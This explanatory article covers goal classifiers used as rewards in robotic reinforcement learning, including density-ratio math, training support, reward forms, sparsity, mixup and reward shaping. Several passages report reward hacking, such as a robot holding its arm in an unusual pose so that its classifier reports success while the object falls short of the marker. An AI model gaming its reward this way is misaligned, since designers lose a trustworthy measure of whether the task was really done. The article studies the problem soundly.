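# Goal classifiers as reward functions: sparse signals, reward hacking and states outside the training data

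## Specifying a task by examples of the finished result

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a task by trial and error. A learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the numerical score its results receive. In a video game, the points can serve as the score. A robot arm working at a bookshelf has no points, so an engineer would have to write a program that detects from the camera image whether the task is done. A goal classifier replaces that program. A person collects pictures of the finished task, trains a neural network to distinguish them from other pictures, and uses the network's output as the score.

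In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot arm try to place a book on a shelf with two empty slots. The arm started each attempt from a random position with the book already in its gripper, and a book in either slot counted as success. Its only input was a colour camera image of 84 by 84 pixels, with no reading of its joint angles or gripper position. A person specified the task by supplying 80 photographs of the book correctly shelved, some in each slot.

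### States, actions, policies and returns

A *state* is what the robot can observe of its situation at one moment, which for the bookshelf task is the camera image. An *action* is what the robot does next, here a small movement of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that chooses actions, in practice a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each possible action. One attempt produces a *trajectory*, an alternating sequence of states and actions. At every step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that depends on the state and sometimes on the action.

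What the algorithm tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the usual definition of the problem in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, their paper on the HIL-SERL system. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The expectation is over starting positions, the physics of the scene (which the robot does not know in advance) and the policy's randomness.

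Discounting makes a faster policy better, even when the reward itself doesn't depend on speed. Suppose the only reward is a 1 when the book is in place, after which the attempt ends, and γ is 0.99. A success at step 50 then has a return of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, while a success at step 100 has a return of about 0.37.

The *true reward* is what the designer wants achieved, such as the book being on the shelf, whether or not anything measures it. The *proxy reward* is the signal the policy trains on. Reinforcement learning increases the proxy reward, and the designer hopes the true reward increases with it.

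### Why "the book is on the shelf" is hard to program

An 84-by-84 colour image consists of 21,168 numbers, none of which gives the position of the book. A hand-written test would have to find the book, find the slots and judge whether one is inside the other, in changing light and with the arm partly in the way. Robotics researchers have often avoided this problem with extra hardware. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists a thermal camera or a scale to check pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each of these serves one task, so the next task needs new equipment. Singh and colleagues point out that this also undermines the attraction of learning directly from pixels, which was that nobody would have to build a perception system first.

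A robot's own sensors sometimes provide enough information to compute the reward. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote a reward by hand for pushing a component into a circuit board. They could do this because the gripper held the component rigidly, so the arm's position gave the component's position. This doesn't work with soft objects. When Singh and colleagues wanted a robot to drape a cloth over a box, they tried a reward equal to the gripper's closeness to its correct final position. The arm moved there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped.

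A person can easily judge whether an image shows the finished task, much more easily than they can write a program to do it. But one training run on a real robot passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, too many to label, so the person labels a modest number and a classifier extrapolates to the rest.

### The method in three steps

*Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course CS 224R, presents the method in three steps: collect successful and unsuccessful states, train a binary classifier on them, and run reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward.

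The successful states are the *goal examples*. For the bookshelf, they show the book in the left slot or the right one. The unsuccessful states are the *negative examples*, and they are endlessly varied. The book may still be in the air, jammed against a neighbour, lying flat in front of the shelf, or on the floor. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues typically gather 200 positive and 1,000 negative images by steering the robot through the task by remote control. This requires about ten attempts of ten seconds each and takes around five minutes in total. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) obtained negative examples for their baseline classifier more easily, by letting the robot act at random and treating whatever it observed as negative. Xie and colleagues consider negative examples the awkward part of the method because supplying them is slow and, to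 most users, counter-intuitive. People know what a finished task looks like but seldom think about the many ways it can be left unfinished.

In the second step a network g takes a state s and returns a number g(s) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the state is a goal state. Each training image carries a label y, which is 1 for a goal example and 0 for a negative one. Training lowers the average *cross-entropy loss*,

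L = −[ y log g(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(s)) ].

For a goal example, only the first term remains. If g outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it outputs 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the average loss, and training pushes the outputs towards 1 on goal examples and towards 0 on negatives. The HIL-SERL classifiers generally reached more than 95% accuracy on an evaluation set. This is good evidence that they work on images like the ones people collected, but only weak evidence that they work on others. That limitation hardly matters when the network only sorts photographs.

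In the third step, the policy produces the images, and reinforcement learning runs as usual with a reward computed from g(s). The simplest choice is g(s) itself. Singh and colleagues use its logarithm, and many systems apply a cut-off. In *PAKT* (2026), which covers four industrial assembly tasks, the reward is 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. In the basic version the classifier is *frozen*, meaning that nobody updates it once reinforcement learning has begun. Training no longer uses the true reward, so if g is wrong about some state, no later step corrects the error.

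### How goal examples differ from other instructions

A *demonstration* is a full trajectory in which an expert does the task, usually by guiding or remote-controlling the robot arm. A goal example shows only the finished result, which Fu and colleagues describe as showing *what* to do but not *how*. Someone who cannot operate a robot arm can therefore still provide one, such as a photograph of a book on a shelf. A policy trained on outcomes can also find a route that the expert would not have taken, whereas imitation ties it to the expert's actions, which may suit a body with different joints from the robot's.

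Demonstrations and goal classifiers are often used together. HIL-SERL begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and for most tasks a person also occasionally takes over the controls during training. The classifier still determines what counts as success, and the human data mainly helps the robot reach it. The results suggest that this combination works better than imitation alone. After one to six hours of training per task, the policies of Luo and colleagues succeeded in every evaluation trial, on tasks that included inserting memory cards and fitting a timing belt. Pure imitation of a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

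A *goal image* is a single picture of the desired end state, and the reward is some measure of how close the current image comes to it. The picture specifies one outcome, along with everything else that happens to be in it. If it shows the book in the left slot, a book in the right slot scores as a failure, even if the arm began right beside that slot. Singh and colleagues chose the bookshelf task to make this point: their trained policy usually put the book into whichever slot was nearer, which no single goal image could have specified. They had trained the policy with a classifier that they kept correcting during learning; with a frozen classifier, the robot never shelved the book in their trials. *Visual Foresight* (2018) makes the same case for robots that plan ahead instead of learning a policy, since a planner with a classifier as its objective can choose any of the possible goal states.

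Xie and colleagues compared a goal classifier with rewards based on distance to several goal images. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to walk up to a particular object, specified by five example images. The first reward was the pixel distance to the nearest of the five, the second was the distance in a compressed representation of the images, and the third was the output of a classifier that had learned from many earlier tasks what tends to matter in a goal. Over 45 trials, the agent reached the object 33% of the time with the first reward, 44% with the second and 77.8% with the third. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier had labelled data from the earlier tasks, but it does show that a handful of images and a distance measure are far from enough to specify the goal.

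In *preference comparisons*, a person watches two attempts, A and B, and says which is better. The algorithm fits a reward function r so that the probability of preferring A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) is the total reward along attempt A and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The resulting model is also a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, but it classifies pairs of attempts. Adding the same constant to both totals leaves the probability unchanged, so the comparisons show which attempt was better but not whether either succeeded. Nobody has to produce an example of success, which helps with goals that are hard to photograph, such as a good conversation or a comfortable style of driving.

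Sources disagree about whether comparisons are easier for people. The Stanford CS 224R slides call relative preferences easier to provide than scores and add that the method has been "deployed at scale". Singh and colleagues think comparisons are often harder, especially early in training, when neither attempt has come close to the goal. They also point out that an influential 2017 preference-learning experiment by Christiano and colleagues used about a thousand human answers and tens of millions of time steps in simulation, while each of their own robot tasks used 25 to 75 yes-or-no labels and at most 25,000 steps. The tasks and algorithms differed, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

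### From frozen classifiers to general reward models

The first systems trained a classifier offline and did not update it afterwards. Fu and colleagues cite Pinto and Gupta's 2016 grasping research as an example of a classifier for desired outcomes, and Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, used frozen success classifiers as the reward for a real arm that pushed a peg and a flexible clip into sockets. From 2018 on, researchers at Berkeley developed the idea further with VICE, an algorithm that retrains the classifier while the policy learns, with classifiers that need only a few examples, and with the bookshelf robot. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) dropped the separate classifier and learned how promising each state is directly from success examples. By 2024 the approach had become a standard component, as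 in the SERL software library of Luo and colleagues, which includes ready-made versions of both frozen classifiers and VICE. Researchers still train one classifier per task, as *PAKT* shows, but since 2025 they have also built general visual reward models, among them *RoboReward* (2026) and *Robometer* (2026). According to Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documentation, Robometer takes a video and a written description of the task and estimates, frame by frame, how far the task has progressed and whether it has succeeded.

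### The two failures

Classifier rewards fail in two ways. First, the reward can be *sparse*, meaning close to zero in nearly every state that an untrained policy reaches, so the robot's attempts provide almost no information about how to improve. Second, the policy can reach a *false positive*, a state that the classifier accepts although the book is not on the shelf. Such states are typically unlike anything in the training data. Using them to raise the proxy reward without a matching gain in the true reward is *reward hacking*, which papers on goal classifiers often call exploitation.

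Vecerik and colleagues' success detector gave their robot arm no strong cue about where to look for the socket, so they added human demonstrations. Even then, the policies occasionally found images that fooled the detector. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a clear case of a robot fooling its classifier. The robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker, but it learned to hold its arm in an unusual position that had not occurred among the negative examples. The classifier then reported success with probability 1.0 while the object was still short of the marker. Larger and more general reward models have not removed the problem. In a drawer-opening task in *CriticHack* (2026), training against Robometer made robots succeed more often but also go for the wrong object more often.

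## What the classifier's output measures

A goal classifier is trained on two collections of images, goal examples and negative examples, and learns to predict which collection an image more likely came from. Its output can be mistaken for the probability that the book is on the shelf, but the training data contain no such probabilities. The output depends on which images people put in each collection, so changing the negative examples changes the reward for a state even when the state and the goal examples stay the same.

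### The best possible classifier

Suppose the training data are balanced, half goal examples and half negatives. Let p_pos(s) be the share of goal examples that show state s, and p_neg(s) the share of negative examples that show it. The average cross-entropy loss is then a sum with one term for each state:

L = −½ Σ [ p_pos(s) log g(s) + p_neg(s) log(1 − g(s)) ]

Assume that the network is flexible enough to choose g(s) separately for every state. Training can then minimise each term on its own. The derivative with respect to g(s) is zero when

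p_pos(s) / g(s) = p_neg(s) / (1 − g(s)),

and solving for g(s) gives the best possible output, written D(s):

D(s) = p_pos(s) / (p_pos(s) + p_neg(s)).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved this formula in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) for a system in which one network generates images and a classifier learns to tell them from real ones. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so their proof uses probability densities instead of shares and an integral instead of a sum.

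The formula is easier to read as odds: D(s) / (1 − D(s)) = p_pos(s) / p_neg(s). An output of 0.9 means the state is nine times as common among the goal examples as among the negatives. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) use these odds to estimate how likely each future state is. They train a classifier to distinguish states that follow a given action from states picked at random, then multiply its odds by the density of the random states.

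If training uses HIL-SERL's 200 positive and 1,000 negative images without rebalancing, the odds given by the classifier are five times lower than with balanced data. A state equally common in both collections then gets 0.17 instead of 0.5. To pass a cut-off of 0.85, a state must be about 28 times as common among the goal examples as among the negatives, compared with about 6 times for balanced data.

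### The same images with different negatives

The table below applies the formula to an invented version of the bookshelf task with six kinds of image. Two thirds of the clear goal photographs show the left slot. In some photographs the gripper hides how deep the book sits, so a finished task and a near miss look the same.

The random-movement negatives are images of an arm moving at random, as in the baseline of Fu and colleagues. By chance, 2% of these images show a shelved book, but they still count as negatives. For the near-miss negatives, a person steers the arm into failures, keeping it at the mouth of a slot most of the time.

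| Image | Share of goal examples | Share of random-movement negatives | D(s) | Share of near-miss negatives | D(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book in the left slot | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Book in the right slot | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Book at a slot, depth hidden | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Book in the air | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Book flat in front of the shelf | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
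| Gripper covering the lens | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

For the image with hidden depth, the output drops from 0.71 to 0.14 when the near misses replace the random movements. A cut-off at 0.5 would therefore accept the image before the change and reject it afterwards. Both numbers are correct comparisons of the two collections they are based on.

The classifier's output also depends on how many goal photographs show each state. With random-movement negatives, the odds are 60 for the left slot and 30 for the right one, only because the photographer took twice as many pictures of the left. The designer doesn't care which slot the robot uses, but a reward based on these odds is higher for the left.

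To get an actual probability of success from goal examples, one more quantity is necessary. Bayes' rule gives

p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s),

where p(s) is how often the person who supplied the examples was in state s at all, successfully or not. Goal photographs contain no information about this. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* illustrates the gap with a person who usually puts things away at eye level and a robot that mostly works near the floor. If the algorithm assumes that the person visited the shelves as often as the robot did, it concludes that the high shelves satisfy the task better. Earlier methods, VICE among them, made this assumption without stating it.

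*Generative Adversarial Network for Probabilistic Forecast of Random Dynamical System* (2021) derives the formula for a finite set of cells and points out that the output at a point depends on how many data lie around it, which becomes a serious difficulty in high dimensions. With 21,168 numbers per image, no two photographs are identical, so the network has to learn which ones belong together. Often the two collections do not overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that a perfect classifier then exists, with output 1 on one collection and 0 on the other. When they trained a new classifier against generated images that already looked remarkably good, its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. An intermediate value from a real goal classifier may therefore reflect the network's smoothness,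 or training that stopped early, more than any ratio of densities.

### Training support

In the last row of the table, both shares are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The loss term for that state is zero whatever g(s) is, so outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 fit the training data equally well. Goodfellow and colleagues remark in their proof that the classifier does not need to be defined there. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that such points "are never visited during training, and have undefined behavior".

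The *training support* of a classifier is the set of states to which its training data give non-negligible probability. In symbols, it contains every s with

½ p_pos(s) + ½ p_neg(s) ≥ ε

for some small ε, where for camera images s stands for a whole group of nearly identical pictures. Pure mathematics can use any probability above zero as the criterion. In practice the size of the data set matters, and one over the number of training images is a reasonable ε. Among 1,200 images, a group with probability 1/1,200 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, while a group with probability one in a million has a chance of about 0.1%. The exact boundary is a convention.

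A state can be inside the training support without being a goal example. Negative examples cover the state with the book in the air, so it is well inside the support, and the classifier correctly outputs 0 for it. The output can also be correct outside the support, but the training data do not ensure this.

A trained network returns a number for every image, including images of states outside the support of its training data. For those states, the number depends on weights that training adjusted to fit other states. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that a smooth model may generalise beyond the data. In that favourable case, slightly different light on a shelved book should barely change the output.

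Further from the training data, extrapolation can produce badly wrong outputs. Most image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always make confident predictions far from their data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains the mechanism. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor t, the network's raw score eventually becomes a linear function of t, ct + b. The classifier turns this score into a probability with the sigmoid function σ. If c is 0.1 and b is 0, the output at t = 50 is σ(5), or 0.993. If c is −0.1, it is 0.007. The sign of c comes from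 the fit to other data, so whether the classifier confidently accepts or rejects a far-away state is largely an accident.

This argument applies most directly to inputs without a fixed range. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a robot can't move arbitrarily far away in image space. Singh's robot found an unusual arm position that its classifier wrongly labelled as success. This is consistent with the argument, but the proof does not establish that the same mechanism caused the error.

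### Reward as the log-probability of an event

Even a perfectly accurate probability is not yet a reward for a whole attempt. A designer still has to decide how the outputs at different steps combine. Fu and colleagues approach this by giving rewards a meaning. At each step t an event eₜ either occurs (eₜ = 1) or does not, for instance "the book is on the shelf", and the reward is the logarithm of its probability:

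r(sₜ, aₜ) = log p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ).

Since no probability exceeds 1, this reward is never positive. A designer can make any reward with an upper limit fit the scheme by subtracting a constant. The robot needs only a probability for the event and doesn't have to observe it, so the scheme suits a vacuum cleaner that never receives confirmation that a room is clean.

The designer then chooses a *query*, which specifies when the event should happen. The ALL query requires the event at every step from 1 to T, which suits tasks such as keeping one's balance. The ANY query requires it at least once, which is closer to what people usually mean by reaching a goal. The AT query requires it at one specified time.

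A backup equation computes the value of each step from the value of the step after it, starting at the end. For the ALL query it is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = log p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) + log E[exp V(sₜ₊₁)].

Here Q is the log-probability that the event occurs now and at every later step, and the expectation E is over the possible next states. V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da combines the values of all the actions available in a state. For the ANY query the equation becomes

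Q(sₜ, aₜ) = log( p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) + p(eₜ = 0 | sₜ, aₜ) E[exp V(sₜ₊₁)] ).

The event either happens now or, if it doesn't, may happen later. When every event probability is 0 or 1, this formulation leads to the same policy as the usual setup, where the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the attempt ends.

Two four-step attempts show how ALL favours staying near the goal, while ANY favours reaching it once. In the steady attempt, the arm holds the book close to the slot and the event probability is 0.4 at every step. In the uneven attempt, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. ALL multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.0256 for the steady attempt and 0.0009 for the uneven one. ANY is calculated backwards from the last step. For the uneven attempt, it starts at 0.1, then becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, then 0.919, and finally 0.927. The same calculation gives 0.870 for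 the steady attempt.

As Fu and colleagues point out, these equations give optimistic results when chance affects the outcome. Assuming success also means assuming good luck, so the resulting policy takes too many risks. A second derivation in the same paper keeps the physics fixed and lets only the policy vary.

The paper tests the two queries on simulated tasks, using hand-written event probabilities that fall exponentially with distance from the target. In HalfCheetah, a running robot must move to a target position. The average distance was almost the same under both queries, 1.35 for ANY and 1.33 for ALL, but the minimum distance was 0.97 for ANY and 2.01 for ALL. In Lobber, an arm throws a block at a target. The average distance was 0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL, and the minimum distance was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL.

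The direction of the results agrees with the theory, but the numbers support it only weakly. A minimum cannot exceed an average over the same steps, so a minimum of 2.01 next to an average of 1.33 is either a misprint or the result of measuring the two differently. The Lobber gap of 0.11 is small beside a spread of about 0.2 over five trials. The advantage of ANY also disappeared when Fu and colleagues replaced the handwritten probabilities with a frozen classifier. Neither ALL nor ANY got a four-legged robot to crawl to a point 3 metres away. It ended on average 2.71 metres from the goal with ALL and 3.93 metres with ANY.

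ANY has another weakness when the probabilities come from a classifier. Its equation treats the event at each step as independent, but whether the book is on the shelf does not change while the arm holds still. If the robot stays for 30 steps in the state shown in the image with hidden depth, where the classifier outputs 0.14, the ANY query gives a probability of 1 − 0.86³⁰, or about 0.99. A single false positive of 0.99 produces the same result in one step. ALL is much less sensitive to a brief false positive, because the robot has to keep the output high throughout.

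### Four ways to turn the output into a reward

Most systems add up a per-step reward, which can use the classifier's output, p, in several forms. If the reward is p itself, the undiscounted sum is the expected number of steps at which the event occurs. If the reward is log p, the sum corresponds to the ALL query. VICE uses the log odds, log p − log(1 − p). Xie and colleagues use p above a threshold and 0 below it to guard against false positives.

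The next table compares them for a robot that stays indefinitely in a falsely accepted state with p = 0.99. The discount factor is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.85.

| Reward | Range | Per step at p = 0.99 | Per step at p = 0.01 | Total for staying at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |
| p above a threshold, else 0 | 0, or 0.85 to 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| log p | −∞ to 0 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1 |
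| log p − log(1 − p) | −∞ to ∞ | 4.60 | −4.60 | 460 |

As long as every attempt has the same length, only differences between states matter, and all four forms favour the falsely accepted state. With log p, the false positive totals −1, while staying in an ordinary state with p = 0.01 would total −461. The totals for different forms are on different scales, so 460 is not an incentive almost five times as strong as 99.

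An upper limit on the reward matters when the robot can choose between a real success and a false one. With the random-movement negatives, the classifier's output for the book in the left slot is 0.984. Suppose its output for some state outside the training support is 0.999999. If the reward is p, the false success gives less than 2% more reward per step than the real one. If the reward is the log-odds, the real success gives 4.1 per step and the false one gives 13.8. The log-odds keep rising as the output approaches 1, and the training data don't limit how close to 1 the output can get for states outside the support. Programmers can limit the reward by clipping the output slightly below 1.

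When attempts can end early, the sign of the reward also matters, because a robot usually receives no reward after the end. Researchers studied this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the policy's own. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses −log(1 − p), a common reward in that field that is never negative. In its example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the attempt ends. A looping policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1 and to 2 again before reaching the goal.

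The density-ratio formula gives the classifier's outputs, p. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping policy's, so p is 0.5. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping policy's, so p is 2/3. The step back never occurs in the expert's data, so p and the reward are both 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and natural logarithms, the direct route has a total discounted reward of 1.78 and the loop has 2.44. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show more generally that if a perfect classifier gives a fixed positive reward for each correct step and none for a wrong one, looping forever is at least as good as finishing whenever the discount factor is 0.618 or more. The rewards p and thresholded p are never negative either, so a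 goal classifier can create the same incentive to stay near an accepted state without ending the attempt.

A reward of log p has the opposite effect. Every step lowers the total reward, so the policy gains by ending the attempt quickly, whether or not it reaches the goal. This helps when reaching the goal is the only way to end the attempt. In two grid-world tasks of that kind, Jena and colleagues found that policies learned to finish even with the classifier's output fixed at 0.5, which gave them no information about the task. In three other tasks, where an attempt could also end in failure, for example when the agent opened the wrong door or touched lava, the policies settled on poor solutions. A good result with log p may therefore be weak evidence that the classifier is good.

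Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log p − log(1 − p) because it can be positive or negative. The penalty for a wrong step is then as large as the reward for a correct one, and in their idealised analysis neither looping nor stopping early yields more reward than the expert's route. They assume that the classifier always recognises a wrong step. If it wrongly accepts a state, that assumption fails and the robot collects a positive reward there for as long as the attempt lasts.

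## Why the reward is sparse, and ways to make it informative

The policy learns nothing from the reward while the classifier's output is the same in every state the robot reaches, whichever reward formula the designer picks. This is normal early in training, and a more accurate classifier makes the problem worse.

### Why accuracy leads to sparsity

The training labels record whether the task is accomplished in an image, not whether it soon will be. A book a centimetre short of its final position gets the label 0, just like a book on the floor, so a classifier that reproduces its labels accurately outputs nearly 0 for both. An untrained policy moves the arm almost at random and almost never finishes the task. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by making actions that preceded higher returns more likely. If every attempt has a return of nearly 0, the returns provide no basis for favouring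 some actions over others, and the policy can't start improving until it succeeds by chance.

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a reward for exploration should indicate whether a state may lie on the path to success, which a correct success label doesn't do.

The sparsest reward is one given only for matching a single goal state exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues point out in *C-Learning* that in a continuous world with some randomness, the probability of an exact match is zero, so every policy has an expected return of zero. A goal classifier avoids this by accepting a range of states, but a narrower range takes the robot longer to find.

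Two of the premises often fail in practice, which helps the robot. First, real classifiers are not perfectly accurate near the goal. In the invented bookshelf example, a classifier trained with near-miss negatives gives 0.14 to an image that hides the book's depth, so a robot holding the book at a slot receives more reward than one waving it in the air. A cut-off such as the one in *PAKT* removes this extra reward. Second, robots don't have to start from random behaviour. HIL-SERL, for example, uses demonstrations to give the robot successes to learn from at the start.

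Simulations by Singh and colleagues show that sparse rewards can hinder learning even without classifier errors. Using only 48 by 48 pixel camera images as input, a simulated arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 centimetres above the table. One baseline used the true success signal as its reward. Over five runs per task, it did about as badly as a frozen classifier. Some runs learned to push the mug, but nearly all failed at the door and most failed at the ball. Reward hacking can't explain these failures because the true signal has no false positives.

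### How long a random search takes

A task might have 20 steps, where at each step one of two actions moves the robot forward and the other sends it back to the start. A robot that acts at random gets its first 20 actions right with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. It needs 2²¹ − 2 steps on average to succeed, or about 2.1 million. The bookshelf robot took about three hours for 19,000 steps. At that speed, the first success would take about two weeks.

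Intermediate rewards greatly shorten the search. Suppose the robot also receives a reward after every fifth forward step, and the algorithm repeats any sequence of actions that led to a reward. Finding the next five correct actions takes 62 random steps on average, and the robot must also return to the same point after each of about 31 failures. Including these returns, it completes the task after about 1,180 steps. With a reward after every forward step, it needs about 230.

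How far a mistake sets the robot back matters just as much. If a wrong action moved the robot back by a single step, random actions would reach the goal after 420 steps on average, even without intermediate rewards. Moving an empty gripper to a target resembles this version, while a task in which the robot can drop the book is closer to the original one.

### Saturated outputs

The *logit* is the raw score x that the sigmoid function σ turns into the probability p. When x is very negative, σ *saturates*, meaning it becomes almost flat, so large differences between logits become tiny differences between probabilities.

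A classifier can assign logits of −20 and −15 to two states that both fall short of the goal. Its output p is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the first state and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the second. If the reward is p, spending 100 steps in the second state instead of the first adds only about 0.00003 to the undiscounted return, too little to stand out from the random variation between attempts. If the reward is log p, the second state's reward is about 5 higher at every step, because log σ(x) is almost equal to x when x is very negative.

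This difference of 5 comes from how the network interpolates between its training images. The labels don't determine it, because both states count as negatives, with cross-entropy losses of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the two states exchanged logits, the total loss would stay the same, but a robot maximizing log p would move away from the goal.

Images of a nearly finished task tend to resemble images of a finished one, so a classifier's log-probabilities "often increase smoothly as the agent approaches the goal", as Singh and colleagues write. They also warn that small changes to an image can drastically change a network's output, which creates a hard boundary between the classes and makes the reward effectively sparse. When they used log p from a frozen classifier as the reward, they never got a successful policy on the three real-robot tasks, although false positives may also have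 contributed to those failures.

A similar problem occurs in generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns to make realistic images by following the slope of a classifier's output. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that when the real and generated images don't overlap, there is a perfect classifier whose output is flat around all of them, which gives the generator no slope to follow.

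A trained classifier only approximates this perfect one. Suppose its outputs and slopes together differ from the perfect classifier's by less than ε. The generator's gradient is then smaller than

M × ε / (1 − ε),

where M limits how strongly the generated images respond to changes in the generator's weights. For ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.11M, and for ε = 0.001 it is about 0.001M. The better the classifier, the weaker the signal.

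Li and colleagues explicitly draw the parallel with goal classifiers. Reinforcement learning only uses the reward for each state, so a policy usually doesn't follow the classifier's slope directly. But where the classifier's output is flat, neighbouring states have the same reward, and the policy gets no direction either.

To reduce the generator's vanishing-gradient problem, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed minimising −log D instead of log(1 − D), where D = σ(x) is the classifier's output for a generated image. The derivative of log(1 − σ(x)) with respect to x is −σ(x), which is practically zero at x = −20. The derivative of −log σ(x) is −(1 − σ(x)), which is close to −1 there. Using log p as a reward has the same effect for a policy. According to *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the change reduced the problem without solving it and made training less stable.

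### Smoothing the classifier with mixup

Instead of relying on whatever slope a network happens to have, a designer can train it to change gradually. Singh and colleagues used *mixup*, which trains the classifier on blends of two images and their labels:

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The algorithm draws λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A larger α makes values near 0.5 more common, so it blends the images more strongly. If a blend is 30% a shelved book and 70% a book in the air, its label is 0.3. The loss for this blend is lowest when the network outputs 0.3, a logit of about −0.85. Such labels discourage the network from jumping abruptly between extreme outputs.

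Singh and colleagues found that mixup made the reward smoother and easier to learn from. They hypothesize that this smoother reward helped their robots learn from images in one to four hours.

Mixup blends two training images into one that the robot will never encounter. The blended image's label reflects how the pixels were mixed, not how much of the task remains. Mixup therefore makes the classifier's output change gradually between the two images, but the robot may have to take a very different route between the corresponding states.

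### A smooth reward that points into a wall

A robot starts at the top of the left arm of a U-shaped corridor, and its goal is at the top of the right arm. Each arm is 10 steps long, and the bottom section connecting them is 2 steps long. The only route to the goal is 22 steps, but the straight-line distance through the wall is only 2 steps.

Suppose a smooth classifier takes the robot's coordinates as input, and log p falls by 1 for every unit of straight-line distance from the goal. At the start, log p is −2. Each of the ten correct steps down the left arm lowers the reward, and at the bottom log p is −10.2.

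If the reward is log p and there is no discounting, the rewards on the way to the goal add up to about −127, and every further step at the goal adds 0. Waiting at the start adds −2 per step. In attempts of up to 63 steps, waiting gives the higher return, so even a perfect learning algorithm would choose it. In longer attempts, going to the goal is better, but to discover this, the robot has to pass through 19 consecutive states with a lower reward than its starting state.

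Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) describes the same problem in a zigzag maze, where an agent trained with a smoothed classifier got stuck across the wall from the goal. Smoothing can work well when similar images are also only a few actions apart. It becomes misleading when a wall or a necessary detour separates them.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

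Reward shaping gives intermediate states graded rewards. As the corridor shows, doing this carelessly can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe form, *potential-based shaping*, in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

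[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the attempt ends, the designer sets the potential of its final state to zero. If it continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the factor γᵀ shrinks the last term to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the robot's actions can't change the state it started in, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

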